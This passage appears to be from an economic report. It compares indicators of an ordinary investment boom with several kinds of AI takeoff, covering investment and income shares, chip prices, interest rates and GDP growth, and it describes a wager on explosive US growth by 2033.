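| Ordinary boom | Investment share rises and later falls back; income share stays at a few percent | Chips become scarce, then cheap | Rise somewhat with borrowing | At most a few points higher |
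| Takeoff in capability only | Income share flat or falling if σ is below one | Price of a given AI ability collapses | Little change unless investors expect growth to follow | Ordinary at first |
| Takeoff in output, limited by hardware | Investment share jumps years before the income share | Chip rents and memory prices stay very high | Rise early | Explosive only after years of building |
| Takeoff in output, started by software | Income share jumps when computers can suddenly do new work | AI gets cheaper while rents on existing chips rise | Rise abruptly after the breakthrough | Explosive once equipment and firms catch up |

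If hardware is the limit, interest rates and share prices would probably move first, as expectations changed. Investment in computing and chip prices would move next, followed by AI companies' revenue and computing's share of income, and finally GDP growth. Local opposition could slow this sequence. Cunningham and co-authors cite a report that such opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

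A takeoff in capability would first appear inside AI companies. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Such growth is an expected early sign, but OpenAI did not report the share itself, which may still be small if it started near zero. Next, efficiency on the same hardware would improve faster, and then the price of a given level of ability would fall faster. The national accounts might show nothing unusual for a year or more.

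The data from 2026 fit more than one row, because a rising investment share and expensive chips would appear both in an ordinary boom and in a takeoff limited by hardware. Revenue would help tell them apart. In a takeoff, customers would pay enough for AI to cover the cost of the chips, and their spending would keep growing after chips stopped being scarce. Rents on older chips may be an even quicker test. If they rise after a software breakthrough, even though every chip can now do more, computers are probably taking over new work, whereas if they fall, better software is mostly making existing uses cheaper.

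*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a wager on whether US GDP per person, after inflation, will grow at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. The bet measures growth from the previous peak, so a recovery from a recession doesn't count. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will happen, and the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't. At those odds, the first group would break even on average if the chance were 20%. They may need to think the chance is higher for the bet to be worthwhile, because the winnings would be worth less to them if everyone had just become much richer.
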